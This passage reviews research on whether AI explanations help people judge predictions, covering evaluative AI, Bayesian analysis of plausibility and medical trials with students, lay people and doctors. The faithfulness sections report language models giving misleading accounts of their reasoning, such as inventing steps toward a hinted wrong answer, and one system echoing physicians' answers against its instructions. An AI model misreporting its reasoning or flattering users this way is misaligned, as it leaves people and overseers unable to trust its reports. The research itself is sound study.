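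Contrastive explanations have not always helped in studies so far. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite one earlier study in which they improved decisions about emotion recognition and another in which they failed to bring people's trust into line with the AI's performance. For their own paper, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, they asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Contrastive explanations were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular, and the ratings depended on the person and the situation. But ratings are a poor test of the argument for contrast, since its supporters do not claim that people will enjoy having their own answer challenged.

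A sceptic might worry that contrastive explanations are too convincing. They still give reasons for the model's answer, and those reasons are chosen to count against the alternative the reader was considering. When the model is wrong, a doctor could be more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after reading such an explanation than after reading a general list of symptoms.

### Starting from the person's hypothesis

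Tim Miller, whose 2017 review did much to interest researchers in contrastive explanations, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that recommendations are a poor way to support decisions, even when they come with explanations. People who get only a recommendation can accept or reject it, but they get no further help with the decision. Experts then tend to rely on their own expertise, and novices rely too much on the tool.

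Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI." The person proposes a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. It does the same for any other hypothesis the person wants to consider. A doctor who suspected a nevus would see which features of the mole fit that diagnosis and which do not, and could then ask the same about melanoma. The doctor would have to weigh the evidence, because there would be no answer to copy.

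Attempts to show both sides while keeping the recommendation have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer, but only when the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among the answers a person judged correct. False trust was very high with one-sided explanations and lowest with explanations that gave points for and against an answer. The measure is useful because general suspicion does not lower it. If a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, then on average a fifth of the answers a person accepts at random will be wrong, however many they accept. Lower false trust in the same model's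 answers therefore means that people are better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Evaluative AI goes further by removing the recommendation, which could lead to worse decisions. When a classifier is much more accurate than the doctors, as in the mole study by Maron and colleagues, doctors who saw only evidence would have to weigh it very well to match the accuracy they could reach by deferring to the classifier. They might also ask only about the diagnosis they already favoured and, if it was wrong, never see the evidence for the right one. If the model has misread the photograph, its evidence both for and against a diagnosis will be misleading.

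### Where the two views part

People who emphasize that explanations persuade expect little from improving them. If readers respond to fluency, and a model explains wrong answers as fluently as right ones, then a clearer or more detailed explanation will at best change nothing and may increase over-reliance. People with this view would rather show the model's confidence, bring in a second model, or leave the explanation out.

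People who stress effort and fit expect much more from a different design. They can accept every result in which explanations failed to improve on bare recommendations, because almost everyone in those experiments received a finished answer and a one-sided case for it. An experiment that could refute them would have to give everyone the same information from the same model and vary only what people have to do with it. For the effort view to hold, the extra work would have to make people reject more of the wrong recommendations in particular, and do better on new cases once the model is gone. If it made them reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, it would only have made them harder to persuade.

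## What an explanation can tell a person that a prediction cannot

To reject only the wrong recommendations, people need a way to tell them from the right ones. An explanation may not provide one, because methods such as LIME and SHAP compute explanations from the model, which has already given its best answer. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* examines this problem mathematically and concludes that an explanation helps people judge an answer only through what they already know or believe about the task.

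### The task, the model and the model's errors

The paper distinguishes three things that a person might understand. The true rule of the task links every case to its right answer, such as every mole to its real diagnosis. The model's rule links every case to the model's prediction. The model's errors are the cases where those two rules give different answers. Every numerical measure of understanding in the 32 earlier experiments the paper reviewed concerned at least one of these three. Doctors and loan officers mainly want to understand the task, whereas someone whose loan application was rejected may care more about the model's rule and whether the model made a mistake.

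The paper sets out its argument in diagrams. On one side, a line connects the case and the right answer through the true rule, and an arrow leads from the case to the prediction through the model's rule. Comparing the right answer with the prediction shows whether the model is wrong. The other side shows the person's guesses about the right answer, the prediction and the model's error. These guesses depend on the person's intuitions, meaning any knowledge or beliefs about the task, including false ones. When the person sees the prediction, a new arrow joins the two sides, and the person's guess about the prediction becomes perfect. An explanation adds another arrow, but it starts from the model's rule, and no arrow runs from the true rule to the explanation.

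It follows that an explanation can help people work out the model's prediction when they cannot see it. Once they see the prediction, an explanation that comes only from the model can further improve their understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors only if they have relevant intuitions. People without such intuitions do best to follow every prediction, so they can never outperform the model.

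The paper illustrates this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but cannot judge whether that connection is correct.

This result covers only a single case with the model's prediction shown. An alien who remembered enough highlighted words could later sort new articles without the model, perhaps almost as well as the model had. The paper's discussion of longer-term learning allows for this, since it says only that the model limits what a person without intuitions can learn about the task. A complete novice could therefore gain a lasting skill from explanations, but would also copy the model's mistakes.

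### Activating an intuition and expanding one

An explanation can help by activating a person's intuitions about relevance, meaning whether the model should use a feature at all, or mechanism, meaning whether the feature should count in the direction it does. The paper illustrates both with a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Most readers would think that a city's name has nothing to do with whether a review is genuine, but they can't use that belief until an explanation shows that the model relied on the word. They then conclude that the prediction is probably wrong. Someone might also object to the mechanism alone, accepting that education is relevant to whether a prisoner will reoffend but rejecting a model that treats more education as a sign of higher risk.

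In this case, however, "Chicago" was a useful clue. The fake reviews of Chicago hotels in the data were written by crowd workers, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who worked this out would have expanded their intuitions and could use them on the next review.

The same highlighted word could therefore lead one reader to reject a correct prediction and another to learn something true. The highlighting does not show readers whether to doubt the model or their own belief. It also leaves out the theory about missing details, so readers have to supply it themselves. Someone who learned only that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review would be no better at judging reviews of hotels in Paris.

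One remedy is to add information from outside the model. The paper suggests telling readers how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a similar idea with 225 people who judged reviews, satellite images or birds. The descriptions covered how well the model did on particular groups of cases, but gave no reasons for its predictions. They could make people more accurate by helping them spot the model's failures and by getting them to follow it where it was stronger.

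*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* reports an experiment meant to show that intuitions matter in practice. In it, 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and the feature that had supposedly decided it. The researchers had made up the predictions and the explanations. For 106 participants, they also replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which left these participants in much the same position as the alien. This group agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the names. Half the predictions went against what the person's education would suggest, and only participants who saw the names could notice this.

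The explanation itself had a smaller effect. Seventy participants believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When predictions matched the person's education but not their age, these participants agreed with 91% of them if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. Because the predictions were invented, the experiment cannot show whether using these beliefs made anyone more accurate.

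People may also fail to use what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran an experiment with 752 people on decisions where a person may know something relevant that the AI does not. Showing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made people agree with the AI more and use their own knowledge less.

### How much a plausible explanation should count

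Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a reader's knowledge helps. Suppose a model is right 73% of the time, and a reader finds its explanations plausible in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 predictions, the reader will find the explanation plausible for about 66 right ones and 22 wrong ones. A plausible explanation therefore raises the chance that the model is right only from 73% to 75% (66 in 88). If a more knowledgeable reader still finds the explanation plausible in 90% of the right cases but in just 30% of the wrong ones, the number of wrong predictions with a plausible explanation falls to about 8, and the chance rises to 89%.

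The table compares these two readers with one who has no relevant knowledge and one who has mistaken beliefs. The last column applies only if there are two possible answers and the reader follows the model when its explanation seems plausible and chooses the other answer when it does not.

| Reader's knowledge | Plausible when the model is right | Plausible when the model is wrong | Chance the model is right if plausible | Chance the model is right if implausible | Reader's accuracy |
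|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| A little | 90% | 80% | 75% | 57% | 71% |
| Good | 90% | 30% | 89% | 28% | 85% |
| Mistaken | 60% | 80% | 67% | 84% | 49% |

A reader who always followed the model would be right 73% of the time, and only the reader with good knowledge does better than that by judging the explanations. The reader with a little knowledge does learn something from an implausible explanation, which lowers the chance that the model is right to 57%. But the model is still more likely to be right than wrong, so this reader loses accuracy by rejecting its answer. A reader who finds 90% of the explanations for right answers plausible gains by rejecting answers with implausible explanations only if fewer than about 73% of the explanations for wrong answers seem plausible.

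When a reader's beliefs are mistaken, an explanation that seems implausible to them is a sign that the model is right. For example, someone who is sure that place names are irrelevant would find the explanation implausible whenever the model correctly relied on "Chicago".

The calculation also shows why the knowledgeable reader might learn less from better-written explanations. If clearer prose made explanations seem plausible to this reader in 95% of cases where the model was right and 60% of cases where it was wrong, a plausible explanation would raise the chance that it was right only to 81%, instead of 89%.

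### How people use their intuitions

In their 2023 study of intuition, Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model's explanations. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half used an online biography to guess which of five professions someone had. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the model's predictions. For eight of these they also saw LIME's feature weights, and for the other eight they saw two similar cases from the training data, with the model's predictions and the true answers. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on ten of the 16.

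Working alone, people judged 61% of the incomes and 60% of the professions correctly. With feature weights they got 61% and 64% right, and with similar cases they got about 71% right on both tasks, which was better than either the people or the model alone. Copying the true answers of the similar cases would have given them only 63% on incomes and 60% on professions.

The similar cases helped most when the model was wrong. When people had identified a profession correctly on their own and the model was wrong, they ended with the right answer 75% of the time after seeing similar cases and 41% of the time after seeing feature weights. For incomes, the figures were 50% and 43%. Feature weights did slightly better when the model was right and the person had been wrong.

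People gave three kinds of reason for overriding the model. Some had a strong sense of the answer. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver, for example, because they knew something about truck drivers' pay. Others disagreed with how the model had used a feature. The rest noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable, and the similar cases made those signs much easier to see. Mistakes on both similar cases were a clear warning, because the model's prediction was wrong every time this happened.

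This warning came from the true answers, which the researchers had added to the display. The explanations therefore did not come from the model alone, so the result is compatible with the theory. The warning could help even people whose own answer had been wrong. When both the person and the model were wrong about an income, people ended with the right answer 29% of the time after seeing similar cases and 4% of the time after seeing feature weights.

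A few people seem to have expanded their intuitions. One participant noticed that a biography resembled two professors' biographies because all three mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and correctly rejected the model's answer of "teacher". Feature weights more often weakened a correct intuition. In five of the eight cases where people replaced a correct answer about income with the model's wrong one, they said they had only a weak sense of the answer and deferred to the model.

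The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. The gain from similar cases was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the feature weights may not have caused all of the over-reliance. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, seven did better with similar cases.

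### Whether an explanation must be faithful to teach

A model's explanation must be true of the world to teach a person about the world, but it need not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the language model Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Researchers examined its internal activity and found that it had instead used two parallel processes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. A child could still learn to add from Claude's explanation, although a researcher would learn nothing from it about how Claude adds.

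A faithful explanation of a flawed model can mislead people, and the risk is greatest for those who know the least about the subject. A doctor would reject the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, but a student might learn it from an accurate account of the model.

Some explanations are neither faithful nor true. Anthropic also gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint, and found that it invented steps leading to the hinted answer. A reader who trusted those steps would learn incorrect mathematics and misunderstand how Claude had reached its answer.

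A faithful explanation can help people judge a single recommendation by showing that the model used a bad rule. An unfaithful explanation can also help if it contains claims people can check. For example, they can reject the claim that a mole has an irregular border if the photograph shows a smooth one.

Unfaithful explanations are a greater obstacle to discovery. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, while developing its own way of doing the sums. If this happens more widely, language models' explanations will tend to repeat what people already know and leave out any new methods the models have developed.

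Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation has to be for people to learn a model's rule from it. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an imaginary AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The lines were full of similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heat map to find the stretch that mattered. Four groups saw heat maps that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more with the heat maps but no feedback.

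With fully correct heat maps, people predicted an average of 69% of the AI's answers, when guessing would have given 50%. People who saw the second most accurate kind averaged 62%, but the difference between these two groups was too uncertain to interpret. The two least accurate kinds left people close to guessing, with averages of 54% and 53%. Even with fully correct heat maps, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the right pattern afterwards.

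These participants had no prior knowledge of the task, so the experiment supports the theory's claim that explanations can teach a model's rule to people without such knowledge. Because the imaginary AI made no mistakes, anyone who learned its rule also learned the task. The experiment does not show that the skill lasts, since people still had the heat maps during the test.

### How faithful language models' reasons are

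Researchers often test a language model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Three ways of scoring the same reasoning rated it faithful 70%, 74% and 83% of the time. The strictest method required the reasoning to treat the hint as a reason for the answer, while the most lenient could accept a mere mention. For hints that relied on the model's tendency to agree with people, these two methods gave 54% and 97%. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method. Even by the most lenient method, about one in six explanations argued for a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint that had led to it.

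Written reasoning can also contain mistakes when the answer it supports is right. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the text. A reader who studied the steps would learn the mistake.

Other researchers judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The explanations made their predictions more accurate. When language models did the predicting, justifications written after an answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. A person can predict a model's answers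 even when those answers are wrong, and according to the theory, this is the kind of understanding that explanations can improve.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used the same kind of test on 18 models, also found misleading explanations. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model tested, all five of the predicting models made wrong predictions after seeing the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

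The same paper grouped the models into families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations eliminated a net 36% of the predictors' errors, and the substitutes eliminated 32%. Across the five families, a model's own explanations had an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model could have given without access to the first one's workings, and only the small remainder is relevant to someone hoping to learn what one model alone has found.

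## Whether explanations help doctors change the right decisions

If explanations help people only through what they already know, doctors should benefit especially, because they can look again at a mole or an X-ray and judge whether a stated reason fits. Experiments in medicine have tested members of the public, medical students, primary care physicians and specialists, and some report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The results seem to conflict, since primary care physicians did best with no explanation, while radiologists did best when they could read the model's reasoning step by step.

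### Medical students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. About half the students saw only the advice, and the rest also saw a short clinical reason for it, such as the symptoms and blood results that pointed to the diagnosis. Accuracy is the probability that a student finally placed on the correct diagnosis, so it also reflects partial changes of mind.

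Across 3,855 decisions, explanations made students more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is a working draft with several sets of figures. The abstract reports a gain of 4.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.6. Since the advice was right 73.4% of the time, those figures imply a net gain of about 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). The introduction instead reports a net gain of 3.2 points, which is based on different estimates later in the draft, a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4.

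The effect of the explanations is clearer when students are grouped by their first answer. When students had started with a wrong diagnosis and the advice was right, they ended with an average of 75% on the correct diagnosis without an explanation and 88% with one. When they had started with the correct diagnosis and the advice was wrong, their average fell from 80% to 36% without an explanation and to 21% with one. Explanations moved students about 14 points towards the model in both cases, as the persuasion view predicts. But most of the harm came from the advice itself, since wrong advice without an explanation lowered the average by 44 points.

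Khanna and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to infer how accurate students thought the model was from how far their probabilities moved. With explanations, students treated the model as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, which was 4.3 and 3.4 points higher than without explanations. The draft counts anything above the model's true accuracy of about 73% as over-reliance. This is too strict, because a good reason is evidence and can justify extra trust in a particular answer. But if students had been responding to good reasons, explanations should have raised their trust much more when the model was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was less than one point.

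Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw a single diagnosis, and others saw probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities did about 7 points worse if an explanation was added. Those who saw a single diagnosis did about 3 points worse with an explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes an uncertain answer seem more certain than it is.

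### Lay people and four kinds of explanation

The mole experiment by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Each of 623 members of the public judged 12 photographs. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only these, while the others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs or a written rationale. People were right 70% of the time without help and 76% with it, mostly because they recognised more of the harmless moles. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

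| What people saw | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written rationales led to the largest gain from correct advice and the largest loss from wrong advice. Compared with the prediction alone, they increased the gain by 56% and the loss by 45%, so people seem to have deferred to the model about 50% more whether it was right or wrong. The additional loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the four groups were not.

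The losses look worse than the gains partly because of people's starting accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points when the advice is right but could lose up to 70 when it is wrong. A fall of 21 points and a rise of 13 therefore don't mean that people trusted the model more when it was wrong.

An explanation's quality seemed to matter less than its form. When the model was right, people shown a rationale that dermatologists had rated as poor improved by 9 to 12 points more than people shown a poor heat map or a poor set of similar photographs. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

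The rationales rarely described features that were absent from the photograph. More often they cited features that were faint or only partly present. GPT-4V was justifying another model's diagnosis and had been told to list only signs it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident. Their result therefore applies to confident, one-sided rationales, and more cautious ones might do less harm.

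### Whether expertise protects doctors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of various skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without the model, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction without an explanation (about 26 points) and least from the written rationale (about 18), although that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation.

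Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians, who can check an explanation against what they know, whereas lay people use it to form their opinion. This agrees with the theory that explanations work through prior knowledge. But these physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If they would have been right about 11.5% of the time on the photographs that the model got wrong, then accepting every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by only about 11.5 percentage points, because most of their diagnoses would have been wrong anyway.

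The researchers' measure of deference has the same weakness. They classed people as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the model also got right. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions on average. If physicians were right on 11.5% of those photographs, roughly three-quarters of them would have met this definition even if they had ignored the model. The definition also partly explains why the physicians and lay people classed as deferential had been less accurate to begin with, since less accurate people are more likely to get every photograph wrong that the model gets wrong.

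A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students followed the model more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is some evidence that clinical experience makes people more careful, although it could also make them slower to accept good advice. The model was right on nearly 80% of the photographs, but with its help the physicians put the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many may have added the model's suggestion below their own.

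Doctors who start with more correct answers can lose considerable accuracy when AI advice is wrong. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. On everyday cases with correct advice, their accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. On cases with wrong advice, their accuracy fell by 24 points and their choice of treatment plan got worse by 29 points, while their confidence rose.

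Results from Khanna and colleagues' students support the same conclusion. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 10 points among the most accurate quarter of students and by 2.6 points among the least accurate quarter. When the advice was right, they raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.2 points, respectively. The draft reports that the strongest students lost 2.0 points overall, but weighting their gain and loss by the model's accuracy gives a gain of about 0.4 points. More capable students lost more from bad explanations largely because they had more correct answers to give up. This does not contradict the theory, since students can know the right diagnosis without being able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

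Written rationales did help Xu and colleagues' physicians in one way, by making their confidence in their diagnoses a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without the model. A physician who knows which diagnoses are less certain can order a test or ask a specialist, even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

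The most favourable result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The others read one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the short answer (p = 0.04).

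Only the comparison with the short answer tests what the explanation added, but the researchers prompted GPT-4 differently for each kind of output, which changed the diagnoses as well as the text. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. Radiologists adopted right diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the one extra right diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

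The second problem is that the short answer also included some explanation. It averaged 63 words, and the published example mentions the scan findings that suggested the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compared a detailed explanation with a brief one. The published example of step-by-step reasoning begins with the diagnosis and then gives the supporting findings, so it reads much like an ordinary written rationale.

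The advantage over the short answer became less certain when Spitzer and colleagues took other differences into account. After controlling for the radiologists' experience and skills, they report an advantage of 7.0 points that was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The paper prints the same figures for another comparison, so one of the two results may be a mistake. The advantage was about 2.5 points when they controlled for the time people took and the length of the output and of their answers. The advantage over the short answer remained significant (p = 0.016) in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

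The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists were right in 94% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the short answer, which was not a significant difference. This is a weak test because the percentages suggest there were only eight such cases, and radiologists without any help were right in 78% of them, which left little room for improvement.

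Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes. Checking this requires looking at how often the radiologists' answers matched the model's. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| What radiologists read | Cases where the model's first diagnosis was right (of 20) | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
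|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists overrode wrong advice about 70% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 69% to 75% of the time with the short answer, so the detailed reasoning did not help them reject more mistakes. They did better with it because the advice included more right diagnoses and they adopted more of them. The radiologists gave no answer before seeing the advice, so these figures can't show who changed their mind.

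The ranked list led to far more over-reliance. Radiologists usually gave the model's first diagnosis even when it was wrong, although in three of those seven cases the right diagnosis was second on the list. This is a problem for the view that contrastive explanations help, because the list gave reasons why each alternative was less likely than the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list look complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses. The three kinds of output were also wrong about different cases, and the list's mistakes may have been more plausible. The study also didn't test Miller's evaluative AI, which does not rank diagnoses.

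*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain among specialists. Its 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average doesn't show whether they accepted more right predictions or rejected more wrong ones. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Neither increase would be a benefit by itself if it were just as large when the system was wrong.

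### How much depends on the model's accuracy

Explanations improved average accuracy in several of these experiments largely because the models were usually right. In Khanna and colleagues' results, an explanation added 6.0 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.4 when it was wrong, so it would help on average whenever the advice was right more than 42% of the time. For the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding a written rationale to a bare prediction increased the gain from correct predictions by 4.8 points and the loss from wrong ones by 6.5 points, so the break-even point was about 58%. The models in these experiments were right 73% and 83% of the time.

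Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers on the mole experiment, made a similar point to Zewe, saying that lay people did better because they relied more on the model, and that the team was "just able to train very good AI models for this setting". With a worse model, people might notice more mistakes and defer less, so the break-even figures are only a rough guide. The figures also give every error equal weight, although missing a melanoma is much worse than referring someone with a harmless mole to a specialist.

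Explanations brought students and lay people closer to the accuracy they would have reached by copying the model, but not above it. Khanna and colleagues' students put an average of 68% of their points on the correct diagnosis without explanations and 71% with them. They would have averaged 73% by always putting all their points on the model's recommendation. Lay people who read written rationales were right about 77% of the time, compared with 83% for the model. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

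Xu and colleagues found that the model outperformed people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. An explanation could in principle help a doctor recognise these atypical or unexpected cases and so do better than the model. Written rationales may be poorly suited to this, because they leave out whatever doesn't fit the diagnosis.

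Explanations should be most likely to help when a model has a consistent bias, because the same faulty reason appears repeatedly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested this by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Heat maps on the chest X-rays could help clinicians notice that a model was relying on something irrelevant.

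The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The heat maps may have been too hard to interpret. Clinicians cannot tell from a highlighted part of an X-ray that the model has used the patient's age, but they could easily reject that reasoning if it were stated in a sentence. However, a language model that wrote a rationale afterwards, without access to the biased model's workings, would probably not mention age either.

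### Deciding before or after seeing the model's answer

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's may not make doctors more accurate, though researchers often recommend it. Xu and colleagues do so because an early suggestion can anchor a doctor's thinking. They randomly assigned people either to decide first or to see the model's answer first and then reconsider with it hidden. By the second round, the order made no significant difference to the accuracy of either lay people or physicians.

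*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, nevertheless says that whether the model went first mattered almost as much as who was making the decision. That comparison is about deference. When the model went first, the share of lay people classed as deferential was about 8 points higher, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who read written rationales, the share was 19 points higher. Because so many physicians could meet the definition of deference without following the model, the 19-point difference is not strong evidence that they adopted more of its mistakes.

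In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 physicians work through written cases based on real patients with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. After the physician and the system had each analysed a case, the system could set out where they agreed and disagreed, comment on each diagnosis and discuss the case further. To test whether the order mattered, one group saw the system's analysis before giving their own, and the other group answered first and then decided whether to revise. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored it for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

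Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that deciding first makes doctors more accurate. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who saw its analysis first may have scored higher simply because they used more of it.

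Having people decide first also lets researchers see how well they reconsider. Among the physicians who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. But because the system was so accurate, these results don't prove that the physicians could tell its good advice from its bad.

The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from explanations, because nobody saw the system's diagnoses without its reasons and comments. Everett and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial in which physicians worked on the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and did not improve significantly. They credit the structured exchange for the difference. It may well have helped, but the physicians in the newer trial also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier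 trial.

Letting the physician go first also caused an unintended problem. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the system tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of cases when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. A physician could mistake this repetition for a second opinion. The obvious remedy is to have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer. The physician could still decide first.

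### What makes a doctor look again

*How AI-Based Systems Can Induce Reflections* (Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2023) recorded physicians thinking aloud as they diagnosed X-rays with a machine-learning system, to study what doctors do when they reconsider, which accuracy scores do not show. The physicians reflected more critically when the system's answer conflicted with their own, and more superficially when it agreed.

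If disagreement prompts doctors to reflect, a bare recommendation can be enough to start them reconsidering. An explanation would help by giving them something specific to check. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study may have done well with a prediction alone because many of them could recognise a disease once they had its name. A lay person given the same name doesn't know what the disease should look like, so can't compare it with the photograph. If reflection depends on disagreement, doctors may also be most likely to miss a mistake when the model makes it too.

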